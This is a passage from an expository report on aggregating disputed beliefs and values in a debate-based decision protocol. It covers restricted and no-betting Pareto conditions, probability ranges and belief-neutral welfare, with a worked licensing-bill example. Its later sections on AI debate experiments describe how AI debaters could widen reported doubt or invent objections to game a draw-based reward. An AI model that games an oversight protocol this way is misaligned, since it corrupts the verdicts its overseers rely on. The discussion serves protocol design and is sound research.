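If neither waiting nor redrafting removes the contradiction, the protocol should end without a verdict, and the legislature should be told why. The lack of a verdict leaves the industry unlicensed, just as rejecting the bill would. The designer should therefore state before the debate what will happen if the panel fails to agree, and who will decide instead.

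## Counting unanimity only where beliefs are shared

The panel's forecasts may never agree, even after debate, and a protocol that requires them to agree then ends without a verdict. Another remedy lets members keep their own forecasts and limits which unanimous preferences the group must respect. Economists have proposed several limits, which differ in how much the members' beliefs must have in common before a unanimous preference counts.

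### Options whose odds everyone accepts

Gilboa and colleagues used the duel to argue that a group need not respect every unanimous preference. Their restricted Pareto condition is one of the strictest limits on when unanimity counts. It applies only to lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have probabilities that all members accept. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too.

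The factions disagree about how likely each kind of enforcement is, so the licensing bill is not a lottery and the group may reject it. But if both factions think there is a 30% chance that a court will strike the law down, a plan whose outcome depends only on the court's ruling is a lottery, even though the factions still disagree about enforcement.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that a group meets the condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, and its probability for every event is a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. The group therefore combines beliefs and values separately. The result about beliefs is surprising because the condition covers only options whose odds nobody disputes, yet it limits how the group can combine disputed probabilities.

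The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose every member gives an event a 50% chance but the group gives it 60%. Let x and y be two outcomes, and suppose the group prefers x. One option yields x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and another option swaps them. Every member is indifferent, since both options offer an even chance of x, but the group prefers the first. This breaks the condition, so the group must accept any 50% chance on which its members agree.

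2. Now take two events, A and B. One member gives both of them 90% and another gives both 10%, but the group thinks A is less likely than B. From A and the opposite of B, we can construct an event whose probability is the average of theirs. Each member gives this event 50%, the average of 90% and 10%, but the group gives it less, which step 1 rules out. The group's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the members' probabilities for it. Similar constructions show that it must be a weighted sum of them.

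3. Harsanyi's theorem applies to lotteries, so the group's utilities must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The converse is easier to prove. If every member gives an event a 30% probability and the weights add up to 1, the group also gives it 30%. The group therefore judges every lottery by the same odds as its members, and is indifferent whenever they all are.

### What the theorem leaves open

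This theorem allows negative weights, as does the version of Harsanyi's theorem that requires only shared indifference. Suppose a group values the licensing bill at +1 under either kind of enforcement and no bill at 0. These utilities are a weighted sum of the two factions' utilities with weights of −½ each, so the group meets the condition while counting each faction's losses as gains. Brandl (2020) points out in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* that when a group has at least as many members as there are outcomes, a weighted sum of their utilities can usually produce any utilities, so this half of the theorem then rules nothing out.

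As in Harsanyi's theorem, a designer can exclude negative weights on utilities by extending the condition to strict preferences. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, propose a different condition, which counts unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. This condition is equivalent to combining both beliefs and utilities with nonnegative weights.

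The proof also requires that, for any list of probabilities that add up to 1, the possible states can be divided so that every member gives the parts exactly those probabilities. A debate about two kinds of enforcement doesn't meet this requirement, because factions at 90% and 10% agree only about what is certain or impossible. The only lotteries are then options with the same outcome under both kinds of enforcement, so the condition puts no limit on the jury's forecast.

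The designer could supply the missing events by adding a random draw that everyone considers fair and unrelated to enforcement. The theorem would then apply, but with two states and two factions that disagree, any forecast would still satisfy it. A jury forecast of 95%, for example, puts a weight of 1.0625 on the industry faction's forecast and −0.0625 on the safety faction's. If the weights cannot be negative, the jury's forecast must lie between 10% and 90%. With three or more states the theorem is more restrictive, and geometric pooling can violate it, while averaging the panel's own forecasts never does.

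### The no-betting rule

The restricted condition does not count some agreements that seem sound. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) describes Agnes, who has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks success is 90% likely but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks success is only 30% likely, but he will put up the $1 million in return for half the profit, because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Their forecasts differ, so the deal is not a lottery. But the deal does not depend on that difference, because Barry would want it even more if he shared Agnes's forecast.

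Under the no-betting rule, everyone's agreement on an option counts if it meets two requirements:

- every member whom the choice affects prefers the option by her own beliefs and values;
- there is a single set of probabilities that would make all of those members prefer the option if they all held it.

A choice does not affect a member who is indifferent between the two options' outcomes in every state. The shared belief in the second requirement only has to be possible, and nobody has to hold it.

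The licensing bill fails the test, because the industry faction needs a forecast above 75% and the safety faction needs one below 25%. A revised bill with milder losses passes the test.

| | Revised bill, light enforcement | Revised bill, strict enforcement | No bill | Backs the bill if the chance of light enforcement is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry faction | +1 | −1 | 0 | above 50% |
| Safety faction | −1 | +3 | 0 | below 75% |

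The industry faction forecasts 90% and expects to gain 0.8 from the bill, while the safety faction forecasts 10% and expects to gain 2.6. Both factions would also want the bill if they shared any forecast between 50% and 75%.

A split protocol can still reject it. If the industry faction has a weight of 0.2, the bill scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 under light enforcement and 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = +2.2 under strict enforcement. With the jury at 90%, the score is

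0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × 2.2 = −0.32.

If the jury's figure were between 50% and 75%, both factions would expect to gain and the bill would win at any weights. At 90%, the safety faction, which has most of the weight, expects to lose 0.6. Passing the test shows only that the factions could share a forecast that supports the bill, not that the evidence supports that forecast.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected members, the option has a higher weighted total than the alternative in at least one state. In terms of the protocol's formula, an option passes their rule exactly when, for any faction weights, some jury finding would approve it. The licensing bill fails because, with equal weights, it scores −1 under both kinds of enforcement, so no jury finding would approve it.

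The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, the opponent picks a member, and the first player receives that member's gain in that state. A shared belief is a random strategy for picking states that gives the first player a positive expected payoff whichever member the opponent picks. A set of weights is a random strategy for picking members. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, the first player has such a strategy unless some set of weights makes the members' weighted average gain zero or negative in every state.

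Bookmakers could also exploit agreements that fail the test. The factions' support for the original licensing bill shows that each thinks the enforcement it wants is more than 75% likely. A bookmaker could sell each faction a 70-cent ticket that pays $1 if the enforcement it expects occurs. The bookmaker would collect $1.40 and pay out only $1. Support for the revised bill shows only that the industry faction puts light enforcement above 50% and the safety faction puts strict enforcement above 25%. The bookmaker could be sure of selling the two tickets only for about 50 and 25 cents, which would not cover the $1 payout. Gilboa and colleagues prove a general version of this result for risk-averse people dividing money.

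### Which shared beliefs should count

The no-betting rule allows any probabilities to serve as the shared belief, including ones far from every member's forecast. Gilboa and colleagues reason that when members disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so all of them may be wrong.

This makes the test sensitive to the list of states. Suppose the designer adds a third state in which the original licensing bill makes the industry so safe and profitable that both factions rate the bill +10. Neither faction thinks this state is possible, but both would want the bill if they believed the state was almost certain, so the bill now passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say the rule requires care in choosing the states.

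They also discuss a stricter variant, in which the shared belief must be a weighted average of the members' forecasts. The imaginary state then makes no difference, because every average gives it zero probability. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) goes further and requires all members to prefer the option under each member's belief.

| What must be true besides unanimous preference | Licensing bill | Revised bill | Can the formula overrule agreement that passes, if the jury averages the panel's forecasts? |
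|---|---|---|---|
| All members give each outcome the same probability | Fails | Fails | No |
| All prefer the option under each member's forecast | Fails | Fails | No |
| All would prefer it under some average of their forecasts | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| All would prefer it under some forecast | Fails | Passes | Yes |

The revised bill fails Gayer and colleagues' test because the safety and industry factions each lose under the other's forecast. Agnes and Barry's deal passes. If the jury averages the panel's forecasts, the formula cannot reject an option that passes, since a member who gains under each forecast also gains under their average. An outside jury's forecast may fall outside the panel's range, so the formula could still reject the option.

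These tests assume that each member holds a single probability for each state. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the no-betting rule may be too narrow for people who do not. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* gives an example in which two politicians hold the same range of probabilities but still agree for conflicting reasons, so sharing a range is not enough to make agreement genuine. Its solution relies on shared tastes instead.

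### A rule that fixes the weights

The revised bill failed partly because the industry faction had a weight of only 0.2. With equal weights and the same jury, the bill would have scored +0.1. None of the tests above determines the weights, but Brandl derives a rule that does. Under this rule, the group averages its members' probabilities equally, rescales each member's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, and adds up the rescaled utilities.

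Brandl's result depends mainly on two conditions. The first applies when a group is indifferent between two options and one member has no preferences at all. If she comes to prefer one of the options, and she and the group agree on the odds of both options' outcomes, the group must prefer it too. The second concerns a set of options varied enough that every option outside it has an equivalent inside it, meaning one that all members consider equally good. If members' preferences change only for options outside the set, and every outside option still has an equivalent inside, the group's ranking within the set must stay the same.

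Brandl adds four milder conditions:

- if nobody has any preferences, the group has none;
- no member can impose her beliefs on the others;
- small changes in members' preferences do not cause sudden jumps in the group's;
- the rule treats all members alike.

For groups of at least three people judging at least four outcomes, these six conditions lead to Brandl's rule, except when all members' utilities are identical or exactly opposed. It is not known whether the same holds for smaller cases, but the rule is easy to apply to them. The revised bill's rescaled utilities add up to 1 under either kind of enforcement, compared with 0.75 for having no bill, so the bill passes whatever the forecast. The original bill also scores 1, but having no bill scores 1.5 in that case, so the original bill fails.

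A designer with an outside jury could adopt only the rescaling, which would solve the problem of factions exaggerating all their utilities. But the result would depend on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose someone adds an option to nationalise the industry, and the industry faction rates it at −9. The faction's range grows from 2 to 10, so the difference between the revised bill and no bill shrinks to a fifth of its former size. With the jury at 90%, the bill now scores 1.08 against 1.15 for no bill and fails, although nobody's opinion of either has changed.

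### When shared odds hide separate evidence

As in Mongin's urn example, people with private evidence can agree on the odds and all be wrong. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) shows this with a card drawn from a deck that contains one Joker. Alice and Bob can bet on either the Joker or an ordinary card, and will share any winnings. Each initially gives a red card a 49% chance, a black card 49% and the Joker 2%. Alice then learns privately that the card is not black, and Bob that it is not red. Each now gives an ordinary card a 96% chance and the Joker 4%.

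Both members prefer to bet on an ordinary card, and they agree on the odds of both bets. If the group respects unanimity when members agree on the odds, it must therefore bet on an ordinary card. But a card that is neither red nor black is the Joker, so the bet is certain to lose. Averaging the members' probabilities still gives the Joker a 4% chance, and the bet on an ordinary card also passes the no-betting test.

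Mongin and Pivato call Alice and Bob's situation complementary ignorance. They also answer the objection that the restricted condition was never meant for people with private information. The line between background knowledge and new information is partly conventional, they argue, and the probabilities people bring to real policy questions usually reflect what they have already learned.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the missing information can often be inferred from the forecasts. Alice gives black cards zero probability and Bob gives red cards zero probability, so anyone who knows their beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition can also work out that the card is the Joker. A protocol could likewise require panel members to say which states they have ruled out, and why, before their agreement is counted. But this would reveal only evidence that rules a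 state out completely.

Mongin and Pivato avoid the problem by not tying the group's forecast to its members' forecasts. They distinguish uncertainty where everyone accepts the odds, such as a random draw to decide which firms inspectors visit, from uncertainty where people disagree about the odds, such as how strict enforcement will be. In their model, the group must respect unanimous preferences between ways of running the draw once the kind of enforcement is fixed, but not unanimous preferences that depend on forecasts of enforcement. Given some further conditions on rational choice, the group's utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but its forecast of enforcement need not depend on theirs.

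This is close to a split protocol with an outside jury. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), an earlier version of *Bayesian social aggregation*, argues for such a division because combining values is an ethical problem and combining beliefs is a separate one, so the same theorem, or even the same data, need not solve both. The drawback is that Mongin and Pivato's theorem does not ensure that the group's forecast is good. They claim only that their approach avoids the wrong answer about the Joker, not that it finds the right one.

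### Running the test

The no-betting rule is easy to add to a split protocol because the panel has already supplied its utilities. Members only need to report which option they prefer, not their forecasts.

1. When jurors report their probabilities, they also give the lowest and highest figures they think the evidence could support.

2. After the debates, panel members share any evidence of their own, including reasons for ruling out a state. They then say which option in each pair they prefer, all things considered.

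3. If the formula contradicts a unanimous preference, the debater defending the panel's choice proposes a forecast that would make every affected member prefer it. The opposing debater proposes faction weights at which the option does no better than the alternative in any state. According to Gilboa and colleagues' theorem, exactly one of them can succeed, and anyone can check the answer by arithmetic.

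4. If the opposing debater succeeds, the formula's verdict stands. The protocol publishes the weights and explains that the panel's agreement depends on incompatible forecasts.

5. If the other debater succeeds, the designer compares all the forecasts that would make every member prefer the option with the range the jurors gave.

A pass should not automatically overrule the formula. Gilboa and colleagues developed the no-betting rule mainly for trades between people who decide for themselves. They see more use for the averages in the 2004 theorem when a country must act as a whole, such as when it decides whether to build nuclear power plants or go to war. If only the panel members will bear the consequences, the protocol can follow their choice once it passes.

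For a public decision such as the revised bill, the jurors' range can determine whether to follow the panel or the formula. Everyone would support the bill at any shared forecast between 50% and 75%. If the jurors' best estimate is 90% but they think the evidence could support anything from 70% to 95%, the two ranges overlap, and the protocol should follow the panel. If the jurors' range is 85% to 95%, every forecast that would justify the agreement conflicts with the evidence, and the formula's verdict should stand.

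The protocol should compare the final version of a bill with having no bill, because a series of changes can each pass the test and still add up to a bet, which the factions accept only because their forecasts differ. Suppose someone proposes an amendment to the revised bill that gives the industry faction an extra 0.1 under either kind of enforcement, and costs the safety faction 6 under light enforcement but gains it 2 under strict enforcement. Both factions want the amendment, and it passes because both would want it under any shared forecast that puts the chance of light enforcement below 25%. But the industry faction prefers the amended bill to no bill only if light enforcement is more than 45% likely, and the safety faction only if it is less than about 42% likely. Each faction's own forecast meets its condition, but no shared forecast can meet both.

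## Reporting disagreement in place of one verdict

The remedies so far calculate each option's score from a single probability and a single set of faction weights. A designer can instead keep the disagreement in the result. The jury gives a range of probabilities for each state, the panel gives a range of faction weights, and the protocol calculates the score for every combination. If an option beats its alternative for every combination, the protocol recommends it, and if it loses for every combination, the protocol rejects it. Otherwise, the protocol gives no verdict, but publishes the ranges and shows where the answer changes.

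One argument for reporting disagreement comes from the training of AI models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that combine many people's judgments into a single reward score. When people disagree about values, such a score fixes a trade-off between those values without showing how the method chose it.

### The licensing bill with ranges

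Suppose the jury can say only that light enforcement is between 10% and 90% likely. At equal weights, the licensing bill scores −1 at every probability in that range, so the protocol firmly rejects it even though the whole panel wants it. Using a range therefore doesn't prevent the protocol from overriding a unanimous panel, but it does show that the rejection doesn't depend on the jury finding the exact probability.

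If the industry faction's weight can also be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, there is no verdict.

| Probability of light enforcement | Industry weight 0.1 | Industry weight 0.5 | Industry weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.28 | −1 | −2.28 |
| 50% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 90% | −2.28 | −1 | +0.28 |

The designer needs to check only the four corners of this table. With either number fixed, the score changes linearly with the other, so the highest and lowest scores are always at corners. The bill would still have been rejected under a narrower range of weights. With the jury's range at 10% to 90%, it loses throughout as long as the industry faction's weight stays between 0.19 and 0.81.

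With three or more options, the protocol can remove any option that another beats at every probability in the range, but some poor options may remain. Suppose option A scores +4 under light enforcement and −4 under strict, option B scores the reverse, and option C scores −1 either way. C beats A when light enforcement is less than 37.5% likely and beats B when it is more than 62.5% likely, so neither eliminates C, even though C is never the best of the three. If the legislature could also toss a fair coin between A and B, that option would average 0 under either kind of enforcement and so eliminate C. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues prove in *Robust Social Decisions* (2016) that when all such mixtures are available, every option that remains is best at some probability in the range.

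### How wide the range can be

Danan and colleagues also worked out which ranges of probabilities a group may use when its members each hold a range. In their model, a person prefers one policy to another only if the first does at least as well under every probability she finds plausible.

Their example is a European climate policy. The French government puts the chance that warming will reach 4°C under the policy between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. If the European Commission has to prefer whatever both governments prefer, it may use only the probabilities that both find plausible, the range from 40% to 50%. The proof assumes, as Mongin's does, that members' utilities are independent.

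An option that affects only Britain shows why. Britain gains 0.65 if warming reaches 4°C and loses 0.35 if it doesn't, so its expected gain is the probability of 4°C minus 0.35. Britain expects to gain at least 0.05, and France is indifferent. If the Commission considered a 30% probability plausible, it would expect a loss at that probability and could not join Britain in preferring the option.

If the two ranges didn't overlap, the Commission would have to ignore one government's utilities. If a member has a single firm forecast, the group must either adopt exactly that forecast or ignore her utilities. So letting the group report a range doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems when each member holds a single forecast. The firm rejection of the licensing bill is an example.

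Danan and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, which counts unanimity only when everyone values the possible outcomes the same way. Suppose each option leads to one of two outcomes and everyone agrees which is better. If everyone prefers the same option, they all think it is more likely to bring the better outcome. Under this condition, the Commission's range may include any weighted average of probabilities that the governments find plausible, so it can run from 10% to 60%. The limits would be the same if the French range were only 10% to 30% and the ranges did not overlap.

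The range cannot extend to 70%. Imagine a prize that everyone would welcome. One option awards it if warming stays below 4°C, and the other is a lottery with a 35% chance of winning it. Both governments think warming has at least a 40% chance of staying below 4°C, so both prefer the first option. At 70%, the Commission would give that option only a 30% chance of awarding the prize, so it would choose the lottery against both governments' preference.

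The licensing factions disagree about which kind of enforcement is better, so this condition doesn't preserve their agreement on the bill. But it does keep the group's range within 10% to 90%, the span of their forecasts. Danan and colleagues also show that in their model the condition is equivalent to Gayer and colleagues' test, which requires every member to prefer an option under every member's forecast. A protocol that keeps its range within the panel's forecasts will recommend any option that passes this test, whatever the weights. If the weights run from 0 to 1 and the probabilities cover the panel's full range, it will recommend only options that pass the test.

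### How narrow the range can be

Both conditions would let a group report less doubt than its members have. Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura address this problem in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. They begin with the strong requirement that a group can't say one option is at least as good as another if no member can say so. However, shared doubt can be spurious, just as a shared preference can.

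In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform, and each puts the chance of state A between 20% and 80%. The reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob the reverse. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Each politician's expected utility from the reform could be anywhere from −50 to +10, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good. But the reform beats the status quo for Ann only if the chance of state A is near 80%, and for Bob only if it is near 20%. At equal weights the reform scores −20 in both states, so the group should prefer the status quo.

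As a result, a group that respects all such doubts must usually take its utilities from one member alone.

Kurata and Nakamura's weaker condition applies only when members value the outcomes in the same way. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so that each would accept it only if state A has a probability of at least 70%. Ann puts that probability between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, yet Danan and colleagues' weaker condition would let the group settle on 80% and approve the reform.

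Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by requiring that, whichever probability is picked from each member's range, the group keeps at least one weighted average of those picked. If Ann's figure is 60% and Bob's is 30%, the group must keep a figure between them, and the reform loses at every such figure.

A single figure of 50% would satisfy the condition here, because it lies between any figure in Ann's range and any in Bob's. But if both ranges were 20% to 80%, both politicians might choose 20%, or both might choose 80%, so the group would have to keep the full range from 20% to 80%. By this standard, when all the jurors give the same range, the protocol should report that whole range.

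The condition is less restrictive when each juror gives a single number. A designer could then average one juror's 10% and another's 90% to get 50% without violating it. The theory permits reporting a range here but doesn't require it, so the designer needs another reason to report one.

### Rejecting a bet without knowing who is right

The economists Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) give such a reason in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*. They imagine a planner who is sure that somebody's beliefs are mistaken but can't tell whose. The planner treats every weighted average of people's forecasts as reasonable, and ranks one outcome above another only if total welfare is at least as high under every such average and higher under at least one. They call this criterion belief-neutral. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes it as a special case of Danan and colleagues'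 framework.

Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Joe was 90% sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Bob was 90% sure that it didn't. They bet $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. But the $100 just moves from one to the other, so together they lose the $50 spent on the new pillow, whoever is right.

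At equal weights, the criterion rejects the licensing bill for the same reason. The no-betting rule is weaker here. It does not endorse the panel's agreement on the bill, but it cannot rank having no bill above passing it, because both factions prefer to pass it.

If Joe's welfare counts for much more than Bob's, the bet looks good under Joe's forecast and may look bad under Bob's, so the criterion gives no answer. Brunnermeier and colleagues also give a version of the criterion that doesn't need weights. For each reasonable forecast, the planner looks for another arrangement that would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Under Joe's forecast, the bet moves an expected $80 from Bob to Joe. Bob could instead pay Joe $80, and they would keep the pillow. Under Bob's forecast, Joe could pay Bob. So the bet is wasteful under every reasonable forecast.

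This reasoning could again lead to rejecting the licensing bill when the weights are uncertain. With the jury's figure at 90% and the industry faction's weight at 0.9, the bill is worth +0.6 to the industry faction and −2.6 to the safety faction, so it scores +0.28. Suppose the safety faction could instead make a payment that costs it 1 and benefits the industry faction by 1. Both factions would be better off than with the bill, and the score would be +0.8. If the jury's figure were 10%, the payment would go the other way.

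The right payment depends on the right forecast, which nobody knows. Brunnermeier and colleagues answer that the planner can still favour the status quo if no arrangement improves on it under any reasonable forecast. A harder problem for the licensing bill is that the factions may be unable to compensate each other, since money may not make up for accidents.

The criterion also assumes that people disagree because some of them have misread the evidence, not because each has private information. If all the jurors are wrong in the same direction, the truth may lie outside their range, so a verdict that holds throughout the range can still be wrong.

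### Ranges on the value side

Danan and colleagues consider a group with a range of probabilities but only one set of weights. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) studies the reverse case, where members all accept the probabilities but are unsure of their own values. Each member has several possible sets of utilities and withholds judgment when these rank the options differently.

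They again require the group to respect shared doubt. If everyone ranks some pair of outcomes the same way, this means the group must keep at least one weighted sum for each combination of its members' possible utilities.

Suppose the industry faction can't decide whether strict enforcement is worth −3 or −1. A designer who gives weight to both factions must run the formula with each number. At equal weights, the bill scores −1 if the faction chooses −3. If it chooses −1, the bill scores −1 under light enforcement and 0 under strict enforcement, so its score is between −0.9 and −0.1 over the jury's range of 10% to 90%. The bill fails either way, so the faction can leave the question open.

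The theorem allows the weights to differ between combinations but doesn't determine how widely they should vary. Neither theory covers a protocol with both uncertain weights and disputed probabilities, as in the licensing table.

### How often there is no verdict

At fixed weights, an option that scores above zero in both states, or below zero in both, always gets a verdict. If an option gains in one state and loses in the other, the jury's range determines how unequal the two amounts must be for a verdict. With a range of 10% to 90%, the gain might have only a 10% chance, so it must be more than nine times the loss for a verdict in the option's favor.

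| Jury's range | The larger amount must be more than |
|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 1.2 times the smaller |
| 40% to 60% | 1.5 times the smaller |
| 25% to 75% | 3 times the smaller |
| 10% to 90% | 9 times the smaller |

The pillow bet gets no verdict if the stakes change slightly. In another version, Bob is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, and removing it would bring a $100 benefit. Together, the two men lose $50 if Joe is right and gain $100 if Bob is right. The bet is worth −$35 under Joe's forecast and +$85 under Bob's.

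There is little evidence on how often this would happen in a real debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports an attempt to have a jury of AI models judge 60 debates. Only 38.3% of the decisions were unanimous, so a rule requiring unanimity would have given no answer in the other 61.7%. But these judges chose winners rather than giving probabilities, and the researchers set the results aside as unreliable.

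### Who decides instead

When their criterion gives no answer, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene. This favours whatever is already in place, because the same range that blocks a new licensing law would also block the repeal of an existing one.

Danan and colleagues describe a more flexible method. It gives each option a value between its lowest and highest expected utilities:

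value = α × lowest + (1 − α) × highest,

where α is a degree of caution between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 for every option means judging each by its worst case, which resembles the precautionary principle.

With the industry faction's weight at 0.2 and the jury's range at 10% to 90%, the revised licensing bill, which has milder losses, scores between −0.32 and +1.92. It passes if α is below about 0.86. Danan and colleagues prove that virtually any consistent way of ranking the undecided options amounts to choosing a degree of caution, which may differ from option to option. Even picking one probability from the range is equivalent to choosing α. Whoever sets α therefore makes the decision, so a legislature that wants to keep this power should set α before the debate.

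Deciding case by case can leave everyone worse off under every forecast. Suppose officials may do as they like whenever there is no verdict. They first pass the revised bill, which the protocol permits. A year later they repeal it but impose a fee that leaves both factions 0.1 worse off than they were before the bill. The protocol permits this too, because −0.1 lies within the bill's range of scores.

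The legislature could also ask for one recommendation per faction. It would then see what each forecast implies, but would still have to choose between them.

### How a debater can profit from doubt

Suppose that the lack of a verdict leaves things as they are, and that the jury's range runs from its lowest answer to its highest. A debater can then block the revised bill by persuading one juror out of eight, without showing that the bill is bad. With the industry faction's weight at 0.2, the bill wins across the whole range only if the top of the range stays below about 79%. If seven jurors put the chance of light enforcement at 40% and the eighth puts it at 80%, the bill scores +0.94 at their average of 45%, but there is no verdict because the range extends to 80%.

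A designer could drop the highest and lowest answers before setting the range, so that a debater would need to persuade at least two jurors. When each juror gives a single number, this still meets Kurata and Nakamura's weaker condition, which any figure between the lowest and highest answers satisfies. The designer could also require a debater who wants a wider range to give evidence for the new endpoint, and let the opponent reply. The designer should settle the range of weights before the debate, when nobody knows which weights would block a verdict.

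Jurors may also give wide ranges to avoid being wrong. Over many debates, the designer can check whether events they gave a 60% to 80% chance happened about that often. But a jury that always answered 0% to 100% would pass this check, so the designer must reward narrow ranges as well as accurate ones.

### Rewards without a winner

Debate experiments have usually assumed that one side wins. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that a judge would decide the winner, that their primary objective was to win, and that they were not allowed to concede. In one of Kenton and colleagues' protocols, the judge named whoever wrote the solution as the winner if the answer was correct, and the critic if it wasn't. Theorists have made the same assumption. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett (2025) looks for good rules when each debater only wants to be chosen.

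Treating the lack of a verdict as a draw would encourage debaters to create doubt. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a debater who is about to lose gains one point by widening the reported range enough to prevent a verdict. Giving both debaters −1 when there is no verdict would remove that gain, but the losing debater would score −1 either way and so would still have no reason to allow a verdict.

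Making the reward independent of the verdict would be better. Kovařík and Carey's distance rule, which favours the debater whose figure is closer to the jury's, can do this if the designer uses the jurors' median answer. In the example above the median is 40%, and a debater gains nothing by persuading one juror to say 80% because the median doesn't move. The rule also gives the debate a result even when the protocol recommends nothing.

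Another option is to let debaters agree. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could endorse the proposed solution, neither model had to defend a position it believed to be false, and both could win or lose. In the three pairings where debate helped, adding the critic cut the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct solutions the judge rejected stayed about the same, so the critics did not seem to be inventing convincing objections to correct ones. But those critics were untrained, and a critic trained in a protocol that rewards doubt might learn to invent such objections.

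### Getting AI judges to report disagreement

AI judges may tend to take sides rather than say that a question is open. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), Radharapu, Revel and colleagues tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether one patient should undergo a procedure that would paralyse him but save four others from paralysis. When the models answered directly and could call a question debatable, they were fairly neutral. They took sides much more often when they judged other answers or took part in debates, even though the researchers explicitly allowed a tie. In an early test, GPT-4o usually picked a side unless the prompt offered a neutral option. Judges of debates also tended to keep their initial opinion.

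Newer models may behave differently, but a designer shouldn't rely on AI jurors to abstain when the evidence is weak. The designer could instead ask every juror for a range, as in the no-betting test, so that jurors don't have to decide whether to abstain.

Models seem better at describing both sides of a question than at remaining undecided between them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) examined the explanations that models wrote for their choices in difficult medical cases. The explanations averaged 0.86 out of 1 on a measure of how fully they mention the values favouring each choice, but the models then committed to one choice. A model could therefore help write the report that accompanies a range.

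Such a report could still include positions that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging an answer by two measures. Coverage is the share of people's positions that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's positions that people hold. If people hold four positions on the licensing bill, a report that describes three of them and three that nobody holds has 75% coverage and 50% validity.

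The same two measures, validity and coverage, can be used to compare the limits on the jury's range. Danan and colleagues' weaker condition protects validity, because it excludes probabilities outside what any member believes. Kurata and Nakamura's condition protects coverage, because it stops the group from discarding combinations of beliefs that its members hold. When a range prevents a verdict, the published result should show which jurors gave the figures at each end and what evidence they relied on, so that the legislature can judge whether the doubt is real.

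## Recommendations for each faction's beliefs

A legislature that receives a range of scores still has to choose a forecast to act on. The protocol could instead produce two recommendations, one assuming the industry faction's forecast is right and one assuming the safety faction's forecast is right. But these recommendations depend on whose values the protocol combines with each forecast, and on whether the legislature can change its decision once it knows how the regulator enforces the law.

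### Whose forecast and whose values

The licensing bill has a different value for each faction under each forecast.

| Forecast | Value to industry faction | Value to safety faction | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry faction's (90% light) | +0.6 | −2.6 | −1 |
| Safety faction's (10% light) | −2.6 | +0.6 | −1 |

If the protocol combines each forecast with the panel's common weights, it averages the two values in each row. At equal weights, it advises rejecting the bill whichever faction's forecast is right. If it instead combines each forecast with the values of the faction that made it, both scores are +0.6, and it advises passing the bill whichever forecast is right. The title "recommendations for each faction's beliefs" would fit both reports, so each recommendation has to state whose forecast and whose utilities it uses.

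With common weights, the advice based on a faction's forecast may not be what that faction wants. For example, if the industry faction's weight is 0.2, the revised bill with milder losses scores −0.32 on the industry faction's forecast and +1.92 on the safety faction's. The industry faction supports this bill, but the advice based on its forecast is to reject it, because the safety faction has most of the weight and would probably lose if that forecast were right.

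Common weights are still more useful to the legislature because they show whether the dispute about enforcement affects the decision. At these weights, it does for the revised bill but not for the original. Using each faction's own values only gives the answers its members would give in a whole-verdict vote.

### A law that depends on what happens

The advice could also be a plan that changes as facts come in. Suppose the licensing law has a sunset clause, so it lapses unless the legislature renews it, and the legislature learns how strict enforcement is before the law has done much good or harm. Each faction judges the four possible plans by its own forecast.

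| Plan | Industry faction expects | Safety faction expects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the law either way | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Keep it only if enforcement is light | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Keep it only if enforcement is strict | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Let it lapse either way | 0 | 0 |

A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other available plan is better for everyone, judged by each person's own beliefs. Letting the law lapse either way is not Pareto-optimal, because both factions would rather keep it either way. The other three plans are Pareto-optimal.

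Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a machine following a Pareto-optimal plan for parties with different beliefs must adjust each party's weight after each observation. It multiplies the weight by the probability that party had given to the observation.

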